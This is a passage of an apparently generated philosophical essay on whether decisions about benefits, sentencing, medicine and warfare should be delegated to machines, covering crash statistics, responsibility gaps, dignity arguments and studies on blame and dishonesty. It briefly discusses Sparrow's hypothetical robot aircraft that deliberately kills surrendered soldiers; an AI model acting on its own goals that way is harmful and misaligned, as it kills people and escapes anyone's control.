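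Even with these reservations, there is good evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer crashes than human drivers in most of the places studied. At the rates Teoh and colleagues report, human drivers would have been in about 60 more crashes with injuries over the same distance. Their comparison includes drivers who were drunk or looking at their phones. A careful, sober driver would be harder to beat, but pedestrians can't choose which drivers they encounter.

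A crash count measures whether a car notices a cyclist and brakes in time. It doesn't measure moral judgement, such as how well the car would choose between two people when it couldn't avoid both. Crash counts still support delegation, because hardly anyone thinks a pedestrian is wronged when a machine brakes for her. Once the streets are safer, there is little left to object to, which is why Moor could imagine cars that nobody may override. To make a similar case for its waiver program, a benefits agency would need its own count of wrong refusals, and reviewers would have to agree on which refusals were wrong.

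### Robots and the laws of war

The roboticist Ronald Arkin extended the argument to killing, starting from how soldiers behave under pressure. ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) mentions US Army findings that troops who were stressed, angry, anxious or mourning colleagues were more likely to say they had mistreated civilians. In *Ethical robots in warfare*, Arkin (2009) argued that engineers could build robots that show no fear, anger, frustration or desire for revenge. Such a robot also has no life to protect, so it can wait to see whether a stranger is armed when a frightened soldier might shoot first.

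In one of Arkin's examples, a robot aircraft finds a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered. It holds its fire, and later attacks another tank in a more remote place. Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots that did better than soldiers, "even if still imperfect", could reduce civilian casualties. If he is right, a ban on such robots would lead to more civilian deaths.

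Arkin sent a paper making this case to a United Nations meeting in Geneva in 2014. By then a movement to ban autonomous weapons was growing, and The Fiscal Times' *Here's Why Robots Could Humanize War* (2014) gives the movement's main reply, that taking people out of war would take moral judgement out too. The reply is partly a doubt about robots' competence. Obeying the laws of war takes more than self-control. A soldier has to tell a fighter from a farmer who owns a rifle, and a commander has to judge whether the civilian deaths expected from an attack would be excessive compared with its military advantage. The law gives no formula for that comparison, and a calm robot could still get it wrong consistently.

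The reply also concerns choices that the law leaves to the soldier. George Orwell wrote that, while fighting in the Spanish Civil War, he saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell was entitled to shoot him but couldn't bring himself to do it. A robot that only obeyed the laws of war would have fired. Arkin can answer that such mercy is rare and that massacres by angry soldiers matter more. He may be right, but settling the question would require counting the people soldiers spare as well as those they kill unlawfully, and nobody records how many they spare.

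Arkin's claim is partly about skill, such as recognising a weapon, and partly about moral judgement, such as weighing civilian deaths. It was a forecast. He wrote that "the key word here is ultimately", and he had no record of how armed robots behave to compare with the soldiers' record.

### Weighing errors against the wrong of delegation

All these arguments involve a trade-off between the number of errors avoided and whatever is wrong with letting a machine decide. A short formula can express this trade-off. Let *e_h* be the share of decisions that people get wrong and *e_m* the share that the machine gets wrong. Let *L* be the harm a wrong decision does to the person concerned, and let *w* be the wrong, if any, done to someone simply because a machine decides about her.

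On average, a human decision then costs *e_h* × *L*. A machine decision costs *e_m* × *L* + *w*, because everyone the machine decides about bears *w*, including those who get the right answer. Delegation is better on balance when

(*e_h* − *e_m*) × *L* > *w*

Suppose an agency makes one million decisions, of which its officials would get 3% wrong and a machine would get 2% wrong. Delegating them to the machine would prevent 10,000 errors, but it would also impose *w* a million times. Delegation is better if 10,000 × *L* is greater than 1,000,000 × *w*, that is, if *w* is less than one hundredth of *L*.

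For the family with the housing debt, if a wrong refusal is as bad as losing 3,000 euros, delegation is worthwhile only if having a machine decide is less bad than losing 30 euros. If a wrong refusal means losing their flat, *L* is much larger, and delegation can be worthwhile even if *w* is a good deal more than a slight annoyance. High stakes therefore favour the more accurate decider, not automatically a human as people often assume, unless *w* grows with the stakes. It might, since many people who would let a program settle a parking fine would want a human judge for a prison sentence.

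An official who barely looks at the file may also wrong the family. So *w* should include only the additional wrong of using a machine, which could be close to zero in an office where nobody has time to read the files.

The human error rate should be the lowest the agency could realistically achieve without delegating, rather than today's rate. Comparing the machine only with neglected, overworked officials makes delegation look better than it is. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and more effective appeals in response to the asylum lottery. An agency could also have the machine gather the facts and let officials keep the decision. If such changes cut the officials' errors from 3% to 2.2%, full delegation would prevent only 2,000 further errors in a million decisions, and would be worthwhile only if *w* were less than one five-hundredth of *L*.

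### When the average misleads

The formula treats errors as interchangeable, but it can matter a great deal who suffers them. Suppose that a tenth of the million families fill in the form in a second language. The officials get 3% of all cases wrong, whoever the family is, while the machine often misreads these families' letters:

| | Families | Officials' errors | Machine's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
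| Second-language speakers | 100,000 | 3,000 (3%) | 12,000 (12%) |
| Everyone else | 900,000 | 27,000 (3%) | 8,000 (0.9%) |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **30,000** | **20,000** |

The machine still makes 10,000 fewer errors, so the formula gives the same answer as before. But second-language speakers are now four times as likely to suffer an error as they were with the officials. For them, *e_h* − *e_m* is negative, and delegation is worse even if *w* is zero. An agency can avoid this mistake by doing the calculation separately for each group it can recognise. It must then decide whether gains for one group can justify losses for another, which the formula doesn't settle.

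Errors can also fall on the same family repeatedly. Suppose an agency decides every month whether to pay a family's housing support. If officials wrongly refuse 3% of the time, independently each month, about 31% of eligible families will suffer at least one wrong refusal in a year, but fewer than one in 200 will suffer more than two. If a machine always misreads the same 2% of files, those families will get nothing for twelve months and the other 98% will have no trouble. The machine makes fewer errors in total, but twelve refusals can do far more than twelve times the harm of one. A family can often borrow to cover one missed payment, but it may lose its flat after a year without support. However, as with the blood-type error in the lung score, a mistake that hits the same people every time is easier to find and correct, provided someone is looking.

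The harm an error does also depends on whether its victim can get it reversed. Suppose appeals correct half of the officials' errors, because a family can phone the official and explain, but only a tenth of the machine's. Then 15,000 of the officials' 30,000 errors stand, compared with 18,000 of the machine's 20,000, so the machine leaves more families with a wrong decision even though it makes fewer errors. An agency therefore has to compare the errors that remain after appeals, which a laboratory test of the machine can't measure.

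### If the wrong cannot be weighed

Some people would reject the formula altogether because they think *w* is a constraint rather than something to weigh against the benefits. Weizenbaum held that a patient must never be led to see himself as a mere object, no matter how many others the treatment cures. Someone who thinks the same about delegation would say that preventing 10,000 errors doesn't justify wronging a million people, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient for organs that would save five.

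The comparison with the surgeon is weaker than it looks. If she refuses to kill, the five die of their diseases, and she hasn't harmed them. But if the agency keeps its officials, the additional wrong refusals are its own acts, so it wrongs people whether or not it delegates. A defender of the constraint can reply that the agency doesn't intend its officials' mistakes, whereas it would deliberately put a machine in charge. That difference is real, but it will be hard to explain to a family that lost its home because of an official's mistake.

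Many people who believe in constraints also think that these constraints give way when enough is at stake. They might forbid a machine to decide a million cases in order to spare 10,000 people a 20-euro error, yet allow it in order to prevent 10,000 deaths. On this view, the formula is wrong for small losses, however many, and becomes relevant only when each error is grave. Delegation would then be easiest to defend in driving and medicine, and harder in an office that mostly handles modest debts.

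A family might also waive any claim it has to a human decision, much as a patient consents to an operation. An agency could tell each family the error rates of the program and the official, then let it choose between them. Families who don't mind the machine would gain from its accuracy, and nobody would have to choose a value of *w* for anyone else. But the choice has to be real. If the program answers today and the official in eight months, a family behind on the rent will pick the program whatever it thinks of machines, and the agency will learn very little about how much that family values a human decision.

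## What is owed to the person decided about

An agency that wants to weigh errors against the wrong of delegating a decision to a machine must first know whether delegating it wrongs anyone. If the program correctly refuses the family's waiver and someone has still wronged the mother, the agency must have owed her something besides the right decision.

A correct decision can still wrong the person it affects. A surgeon who removes a diseased appendix without asking her conscious patient wrongs him, even if she has never misdiagnosed anyone. Unlike a jury that convicts a guilty man by tossing a coin, she uses a reliable method, so unreliability can't be the problem. The patient's complaint is that the decision was his to make. The example therefore doesn't show that a machine's correct decision wrongs anyone.

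### Someone to bear the weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that it can. She builds on the idea of recognition respect, which Stephen Darwall distinguished in 1977 from esteem for a person's merits. A fraudster may deserve no esteem at all, but the judge who sentences him still has to take account of the fact that he is a person. Put in steps, Susienka's argument runs roughly like this:

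1. Everyone is entitled to recognition respect, simply as a person.
2. Some roles carry duties to particular people. A doctor owes care to this patient, and a judge owes justice and respect to this defendant.
3. When someone in such a role makes a life-changing decision about one of these people, respect requires that someone bear the moral weight of it. That means endorsing the decision as one's own, for this person, while knowing what it will do to her life.
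4. Bearing that weight takes self-consciousness, embodied experience and a share in human vulnerability.
5. A machine lacks these.
6. Someone who only passes on a machine's output doesn't bear the weight either.
7. So a court or hospital that hands such a decision to a machine denies the person recognition respect, even if human experts would have decided the same.

Susienka distinguishes this from a responsibility gap, which arises when a decision does harm and nobody can fairly answer for it. She is also concerned with decisions that go right. She thinks a judge who sends someone to prison for life ought to feel the gravity of doing so, and that we should worry about one who didn't. She argues separately that handing such decisions over degrades the people who do it.

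The argument depends mostly on the third step. A patient doesn't get better surgery because her surgeon lost sleep over it, so it isn't obvious what she gains. Perhaps the best answer is that the official is imposing a loss on the mother for the sake of a rule, and anyone who does that should be able to tell her, "I have looked at your case, and I think you should bear this loss." A program can print that sentence, but nobody would have looked at her case or reached that judgment. The agency's director could sign the letter, but he has never heard of the family.

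People can also take a decision seriously beforehand, when they choose a policy. The committee behind the American lung score argued over how much urgency should count against later survival, so it seems wrong to say that nobody took the matter seriously. Susienka would probably reply that the committee never considered the individual patient. But the committee owed fairness to everyone waiting, and a member who had come to know one patient well might have been less fair to the others. The patient also still has a doctor, who can explain his position and ask the review board for more points. Susienka's argument is therefore strongest when someone has a duty to the one person they are deciding about, and much weaker when many people compete for the same thing.

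The debt office official's role is fairly close to the judge's, because the law requires her to consider this family's hardship. But Susienka limits her claim to high stakes, and mentions liberty, health and relationships. Losing a flat probably counts as high stakes, but a debt of 50 euros surely doesn't.

She also objects that machines judge people as members of a statistical group. "I deserve a judgment about my case," she writes, "not a report about people like me." This is a fair complaint against a program that refuses waivers by postcode, but not against one that adds up this family's rent and income as the law directs. Officials also generalise from earlier families all the time. Susienka goes further, claiming that we can learn nothing about any individual case from probability. If that were true, doctors would have no reason to consult survival rates before choosing a treatment.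 People can reasonably demand that whoever decides consider the facts that matter in their case. A machine that ignores those facts will make mistakes, so this is an objection to bad decisions.

### Right reasons and moral authority

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2015. In a passage that Susienka quotes, they hold that moral judgement requires abilities such as moral imagination or seeing certain facts as moral considerations, and they think robots can't have these even in principle. Their other argument applies even if the robot gets everything right. They imagine a soldier who enlists because he wants to kill members of an ethnic group he hates. He obeys the laws of war and shoots only legitimate targets, but it still seems wrong to send him if another soldier is available. Since a robot has no hatred, they compare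 it to a soldier who is completely unmoved by killing, and who doesn't act for the right reasons even though he has no bad ones.

The example of the hater is persuasive because his hatred insults the people he kills. An indifferent man is a closer match for a machine, but we blame him for ignoring something he could have cared about, and a machine couldn't have cared. Alrawashdeh (2023) makes this point in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*. She thinks that accusing a computer of wronging someone is almost as absurd as accusing a heart attack of violating the right to life.

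If she is right, any wrong in a machine's decision belongs to the people who put the machine in charge, and we have to look at their reasons. An agency that buys the program to spare families wrong refusals is acting at least partly for the families' sake. One that buys it to cut staff, without checking whether it works, has treated the families carelessly even if every decision turns out to be correct.

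Alrawashdeh objects to machine decisions because they leave victims without anyone to confront, but she would keep machines only from original decisions, which make the rules. She sees good reasons to use them for derivative decisions, which apply the rules, and she counts judges' decisions as derivative. A machine could then sentence a burglar as long as the responsibility traces back to people who accept it. Susienka, however, uses the judge as a main example of someone who must not hand decisions over. They disagree because they want different things for the defendant. Alrawashdeh wants him to have someone to hold to account, and a legislature may be enough for that. Susienka wants him to have someone's attention, which only a person who deals with his case can give. Alrawashdeh admits that many decisions are both original and derivative. The waiver is one of these, because "undue hardship"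 leaves the official a great deal to decide.

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines that Adam has to decide how doctors should treat his father, Zack, who is in a coma after a car accident. If they don't do everything they can, Zack will most likely die and his organs could save three people. If they do, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks this is foolish, but he doesn't object to using an app to work out mortgage payments. Anyone could do that calculation for the borrower, whereas the decision about Zack is Adam's, and the app won't share his remorse if he regrets it.

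Sparrow, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, argues that the weight we should give to moral advice depends on the adviser's life. A sentence that is profound from someone who has faced the dilemma can be banal when printed on a tea towel. Machines haven't lived through anything and can't feel remorse, so in his view they have no moral authority.

Sparrow is mainly interested in how badly Adam is thinking, but Adam's father, Zack, seems to have a complaint too, because Adam owed him some thought and gave him none. Zack would have this complaint even if the app was right and he never woke up to hear about it. This supports the idea that people can owe us more than the right decision. However, Adam owes Zack this thought as his son, and nobody expects the same from the hospital's accountant.

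Moral authority is also a poor guide to who may hold an office. A judge's sentence binds a burglar because the law gives the judge the power to pass it, and a judge of thirty who has led a sheltered life can pass a good one. Sparrow's argument is a reason to prefer a wise friend to an app when we want advice, but a much weaker reason for the burglar to reject a machine that applies the law correctly. Sparrow also holds that when a machine decides, its designers or users become responsible for whatever it does, and that when enough is at stake, this may be a strong reason not to use it.

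### Being killed by a machine

In the debate about autonomous weapons, the claim that machine decisions violate dignity became an argument for a ban. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that killing someone is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether that killing is justified. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality and so should not have power over life and death. He raised the possibility that letting robots kill is wrong in itself, however well they comply with the laws of war.

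If so, Arkin's forecast that robots will kill fewer civilians doesn't answer the objection. A robot that attacks only lawful targets still treats each of them as something that matched a description. Someone facing a soldier can at least hope to be recognised as a fellow human being, as Orwell recognised the man holding up his trousers and decided not to shoot him.

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied that a victim is not evidently better off if a person does the killing. The victim dies either way and may have suffered just as much. Having a human involved can make little difference. An artillery crew, for example, fires at coordinates twenty kilometres away without considering the people there individually, and those people have no one to plead with.

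Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that being wronged isn't the same as being worse off. If a neighbour secretly reads my letters, I may be no worse off, but I still have a complaint. This addresses Birnbacher's comparison but not the case of the artillery crew. If dignity requires a human being to consider each death, then much of the long-range killing in modern war has violated it, and a ban on autonomous weapons would leave most of that killing in place. Defenders can accept this consequence, but then they are objecting to a way of killing that armies adopted long before autonomous weapons.

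Susienka sets weapons apart from her own cases because decisions in battle are often too fast for anyone to take back control, and soldiers have no relationship of care with their targets. The stakes are higher in war, but a soldier owes his enemy far less than a judge owes a defendant. So if machine decisions do deny people respect, a courtroom is a clearer example than a battlefield, because a court has time and hearing the defendant is part of its job.

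### A right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones. Whether any country's law already provides such a right is a separate question. The philosopher John Tasioulas also defended the moral right in 2022, arguing that how a decision is made can matter as well as how good it is. A defendant may have reason to want a judge who can take responsibility for the sentence and who relates to him as a fellow citizen.

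Susienka also cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq as an advocate, but his 2020 article "A Right to a Human Decision" is largely sceptical. Huq considered four possible grounds for the right:

- the accuracy of decisions across the population
- people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons
- the need for properly reasoned and individual decisions
- the harm that machine decisions may do to others

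He found that none of them justifies a general right. He proposed instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one made by a system that predicts reliably and meets standards of due process, privacy and equality.

The debt office shows why Huq's doubts are serious. A program may well be more accurate than the officials. Whether an official or a program decides, the agency can invite the mother to explain her situation and send her reasons, and an official may reason from stereotypes as easily as a program does. But under Huq's alternative, no one bears the burden of deciding her case. It is easier to judge whether she is owed that by looking at a human decision that hardly counts as one, and at a person who would prefer the machine.

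The official who handles sixty files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If she glances at the total, refuses the waiver and signs, the family has had a human decision, but she hasn't read the mother's letter. By Susienka's own standard nobody has borne the weight, so a right to a human decision would be worth very little if it guaranteed only a human. It has to be a right to someone's attention, which means the official would have to read the file, be free to decide either way, and be willing to stand by the result.

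If it takes an hour to decide a waiver properly, the agency must pay seven or eight officials to do the work that one does now by spending eight minutes on each. If it won't pay for them, keeping the one official doesn't protect anyone's dignity. One might reply that she could still notice something, and that a family can appeal to her conscience but not to a program's. That possibility is worth something if officials sometimes act on it, but if they never do, keeping her doesn't help the family and may lead to more mistakes.

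An agency could also spend less by having the machine do the calculation first. If the weight consists in endorsing this decision for this family, the official can still bear it, provided that she reads the file and really could disagree. The family hardly seems to need her at all when the program grants the waiver. Susienka's argument seems to imply that the mother is wronged even then, since a correct decision in her favour can change her life too, but few mothers would agree. More plausibly, we owe people a human decision when we impose a loss on them, because someone should justify the loss to them. An agency could then let the program grant waivers by itself and send every refusal to an official who has an hour to review it.

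Suppose an asylum applicant in Miami around 2003 learns that his judge grants asylum to 5% of Colombians, and he would rather have the most accurate program available decide his case. If the court insists on the human judge for the sake of his dignity, it overrules his own wishes about how he is treated in a decision that may determine whether he lives, which seems disrespectful. Susienka accepts this point for people who have suffered biased treatment and says she doesn't mean to deny them an AI judge. So if there is a right to a human judge, its holder should be able to waive it.

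He prefers a program to this judge but might well prefer a fair judge to both, so his choice doesn't show that human attention is worthless to him. He also can't always choose for everyone involved. Susienka notes that judges owe justice and respect to victims too, so a burglar who waives his own claim to a human judge hasn't waived his victim's.

### What people say they want

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine psychology studies. Participants disliked having machines make driving, legal, medical and military decisions with moral stakes, partly because they thought machines can neither fully think nor feel. In two of the studies, the aversion persisted even when the decisions had good outcomes. These participants seem to share Susienka's conclusion and some of her reasons for it.

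In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans who matched the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant rated 12 uses of AI from a list of 100, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), and ticked which of several descriptions applied. Each use received about 70 ratings. The table gives the results for some decisions by public bodies and hospitals.

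| Use of AI | Acceptability | "Risky" | "Unnatural" | "Reduces accountability" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 50% | 62% |
| Asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 46% | 72% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 50% | 67% |
| Eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 20% | 60% |
| Traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 | 55% | 25% | 52% |
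| Triage in emergency departments | 3.75 | 68% | 38% | 46% |

All six ratings are below the midpoint of 4, but people found a machine that decides on benefits much less objectionable than one that passes sentence. Accountability hardly explains the difference, since about the same share of people thought each use reduced accountability. Far more people found machine sentencing risky and unnatural. The wording may also have mattered, because only the question about sentencing ruled out human review. Eriksson and colleagues didn't ask how acceptable it is for human officials to make the same decisions, so a low rating doesn't show that people would prefer an official.

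Others have made this comparison, and their results depend on the machine's job. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) told people about companies that used either an AI or a human executive to check that they were following ethical rules. In a study of 259 people, those who read about the AI were slightly more willing to buy the company's shoes (4.88 out of 7, compared with 4.53). The effect size (the difference divided by the typical spread of answers) was 0.26; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. It was 0.73 in a study of 299 people that described a bank and used a broader measure of approval. Participants suspected ulterior motives more in the executives than in the AI.

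In their last experiment, 302 people used a slider to indicate whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes, with 100 as the strongest preference for the AI. The average was 46.9 for applying rules the company had already adopted and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be, an effect size of 0.34. Given how widely the answers varied, 46.9 is statistically indistinguishable from no preference. So when people compared the two, they minded the AI less for applying rules than for setting them, but didn't favour it for either job.

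Two further papers help explain what people dislike about machines making moral decisions. For the position paper *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 150 Americans to choose among AI systems that were equally accurate but reasoned differently. For 5 of 16 tasks, including bail and medical allocation, a majority preferred a system that reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person. People evidently care how a machine reaches its decision, though participants could not choose a human instead, and OpenAI partly funded the work. Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* reports four studies with 2,604 people. Participants expected artificial advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones, meaning more inclined to judge acts by the total good they do, and they distrusted utilitarian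 advisers. Some of the aversion to moral machines may therefore be aversion to utilitarianism, and builders could make machines that reason differently.

### Why attitudes don't settle it

Most participants in these studies judged as outsiders: members of the public, consumers or possible users. None of the studies asked families who had just lost a waiver. Even a perfect survey of such families wouldn't settle what the agency owes them. Sparrow points to the history of slavery as proof that most people can be wrong about what is ethical. Whether a defendant has a claim to a human judge doesn't depend on how his neighbours feel about a machine deciding his case.

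In a 2021 poll, more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. Susienka treats the result as a reason to ask how people came to trust one another so little, not as permission to go ahead. That is reasonable, but if she can discount people's enthusiasm for machines, her opponents can also discount their aversion to them.

Attitudes may also change with familiarity. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of it, with a correlation of 0.22. That doesn't prove that experience changes minds, since people who like AI also use it more. But if being sentenced by a machine denies defendants respect today, getting used to it presumably won't change that, even if experience does make people more accepting.

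Attitudes matter in a different way, because respect depends partly on convention. Keeping a hat on at a funeral insults the family only where people customarily take hats off. If most families take an automated refusal as a sign that nobody thought them worth an hour, an agency that sends one shows them disregard if it knows this and could easily spare the hour. In a country where families welcomed a prompt letter and found interviews humiliating, the same program might insult nobody. On this account, the wrong is real but varies in size from place to place, and an agency can't estimate it without asking the families it refuses.

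## What happens to the people who hand decisions over

Handing waiver decisions to a program affects the agency's staff as well as the families. When an official decides, the agency knows whom to ask about a bad refusal. She has to be willing to turn a family down herself, and she gets a lot of practice at judging hardship. All of this would change even if the program decided every case correctly.

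### Harm that nobody controlled

When a machine does harm, we can usually work out whose fault it was. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the example of a candle. If a man burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way, he is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks responsibility depends on control. We can fairly hold someone responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives. The operator of a machine learns from its manual what to expect, so control and responsibility pass from the maker to her.

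Machines that learn upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adjust to the building's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and missing her meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The long wait isn't a defect either, since anything that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and calls such cases a responsibility gap. Society could close the gap by giving up learning machines, but he considers that unrealistic.

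He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the danger. This point deserves more than a footnote, because an agency that trains a program on old waiver decisions chooses to go ahead knowing that the program will wrongly refuse some families, even though it can't predict which ones.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, draws a stricter conclusion, that it would be wrong to send robots to war when nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He argues that it would be unjust to hold the programmers, the commanding officer or the robot responsible. Yet he thinks we owe even our enemies someone who answers for their deaths, and that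 we treat them "like vermin" if nobody does. He accepts that every war includes some deaths for which nobody can fairly answer, and objects only to weapons that typically cause them.

The argument applies only to a robot with something like its own goals. Sparrow himself says a missile that just steers itself to a target raises no new question. By 2021 he held that designers or users become responsible for whatever a machine decides.

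Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller had similarly argued in 2008 that a computer system, however independently it behaves, remains tied to people because they designed it and use it for their own purposes. Calling the system a moral agent draws attention away from those people, who may welcome this.

Matthias and his critics disagree less once we separate the meanings of "responsible". *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises an expert report for the European Commission on driverless cars, which lists five possible gaps in responsibility. After a harm, there may be nobody to explain it publicly, nobody to blame or nobody to pay compensation. Beforehand, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it, or nobody inclined to take that duty on.

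Suppose the waiver program has learned to refuse families who write short letters. The agency can repay the money, its director can explain what happened, and someone can check next year's refusals. If the engineers tested the program carefully and still missed the pattern, perhaps nobody is to blame. But a refused family can still get nearly everything it needs, so the responsibility gap is much narrower than Matthias feared.

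Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose filling even this part. A person of high enough standing could accept what they call "blank check" responsibility, agreeing in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. The agency's director could do the same for the waiver program, and families would then have someone to confront. However, agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty, and a director who has changed jobs before anyone discovers the errors may have given up very little.

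Matthias later described the obstacle differently. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. If so, the problem is that nobody is strong enough to hold those in control accountable, rather than that nobody had control.

### Danaher's welcome for some gaps

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are good for us, while most people in this debate want to close them or deny that they exist. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and none cancels the others. For example, if a doctor has time to save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, she will fail someone she owed care to, whichever one she saves.

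Danaher borrows an explanation of this from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who compared conflicts of belief with conflicts of desire. Someone who thinks he married on a Friday drops that belief when he learns it was a Saturday, but someone who gives up a summer in New York for a beach holiday may go on wishing he had seen New York. Williams thought moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire, so the doctor's obligation to the patient she lost stays with her as regret.

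People cope with tragic choices by pretending that nothing was lost, by accepting the choice and the guilt as their own, or by getting someone else to choose. Danaher sees drawbacks in each. Pretending means hiding from the truth. Accepting the guilt can be crushing, and the public tends to punish whoever chose. Handing the choice to someone else may only move the suffering to them, as when Facebook pays moderators to look at traumatic posts so that its users don't have to. As far as anyone can tell, a machine wouldn't suffer, but the relief lasts only if we don't trace responsibility back to the people who switched it on. Danaher would therefore leave the gap in responsibility open, provided that the machine is reliable and that people have openly discussed whether the choice really is tragic.

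The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegation can reduce responsibility. He argues that hospital managers who choose a machine to draw up a budget should answer for it as fully as if they had drawn it up themselves. Danaher replies that the choice to delegate can be blameless even when the result is painful. Two farmers who disagree about a shared field may be right to let an arbitrator divide it, and they needn't defend the line he draws. Danaher adds that nobody should have to bear blame for a tragic choice in the first place.

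This last reply is a problem for Danaher's own argument. If the doctor deserves no blame for saving one patient rather than the other, we should stop blaming her, and we don't need a machine for that. Danaher answers that habits of blame are stubborn and that machines might be disruptive enough to break them. He may be right, but this is a hope about how people will react, and it makes the machine a way to get them to treat doctors as they should have all along.

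### Rationing care without anyone to answer for it

Danaher himself writes about rationing in medicine, and part of his argument holds up well there. The surgeon doesn't have to choose whether Carla or David gets the donor's lungs, because the allocation score has already ranked them. She may grieve for the patient who misses out, but she didn't pass him over, and his relatives have no reason to accuse her of it.

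This relief doesn't depend on a responsibility gap. The lung committee chose the weights and published them, and when patients with type O blood began to lose out, the committee had to explain why and change the curve. If everyone had agreed that the ranking was nobody's responsibility, those patients would have had nobody to complain to. Danaher says that much of the benefit comes from lifting responsibility in advance, so that people no longer see the choice as theirs to make. That is kind to the surgeon, but somebody still has to see it as their job to look for mistakes. Danaher suggests insurance funds for unexpected harm, which could compensate a widow but wouldn't have helped anyone find the faulty curve.

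A harder case is a program that divides a hospital's budget between dialysis, cancer drugs and psychiatric beds. Critics of Danaher point out that programming such a trade-off forces people to state it exactly, which could make the choice more painful. He replies that engineers can build systems that obscure how they weigh the options, and that this is sometimes an advantage. It is an advantage for the managers, but a kidney patient who loses his dialysis place still bears the result, and now he can't find out what his treatment was weighed against or argue that the weighing was wrong.

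Some shortages also result from earlier decisions. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients faces a tragic choice, but a ministry may have decided years earlier to buy fewer ventilators. If people come to see the whole situation as a tragedy for the machine to handle, the ministry escapes responsibility along with the doctor. Danaher acknowledges that people may dodge responsibility by calling a choice tragic, and wants a public discussion before anyone delegates, but the ministry would probably run that discussion.

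So his argument gives us a good reason to spare the person at the bedside, but little reason to spare whoever set the rule or the budget. It hardly applies to the debt office, because under the law the public's claim to 3,000 euros already gives way to undue hardship. An official who gets this wrong has made a mistake rather than a tragic choice.

### Blame in the laboratory

Machines may already be changing who gets blamed for decisions. When Lufthansa's fares jumped after a competitor went bankrupt in 2017, the airline blamed its automated booking system, and public officials have similarly denied responsibility for debts generated by automated systems. The head of Germany's cartel office said that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people can avoid blame by delegating decisions to machines.

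In one experiment, 149 people at a German university each solved ten picture puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would count towards a third person's pay. For about half of them the agent was another participant, and for the rest it was a program. The program made errors about as often as the people in the room, so participants had no reason to think it better or worse. One of the ten puzzles, picked at random, decided whether the third person got the money. Participants also said how much they would add to or take from another person's earnings, up to 4 euros either way, depending on whether the task was delegated and whether it succeeded.

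After a failure, people who had relied on their own work received 0.85 euros on average, while those who had delegated to the program received 1.30 euros. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. When the agent was human, the averages were 0.73 and 0.83 euros, a gap that could easily be chance. After a success, delegating made no clear difference to what people received.

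This evidence is weaker than it appears. Feier and colleagues made four such comparisons and only one passed the usual 5% threshold, which would happen by chance nearly a fifth of the time if the comparisons were independent. They also don't report a direct test of whether the gap was larger for programs than for human agents. They write of people ridding themselves of guilt, but they measured how leniently others treated the delegators, not how anyone felt.

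Participants didn't take much advantage of this leniency. About 56% delegated to the program and 46% to a person, a difference that could be due to chance. In both cases, those who thought they had made more errors were more likely to delegate. They mostly seem to have been trying to get the third person paid. A company or an agency that knows about the leniency might behave less well. Blame can also shift onto a human supervisor who had little control over the machine.

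### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues looked at what people ask machines to do for them. In the first experiment, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned a cent for each point reported, so reporting a six paid six cents whatever the die showed. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had to instruct a simple program to do it. In a second experiment, with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. The two experiments had nearly the same results.

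| Who reported the rolls | What participants had to do | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | State what to report for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Pick one of three sets of past reports: accurate, sometimes inflated, or always six | about 50% |
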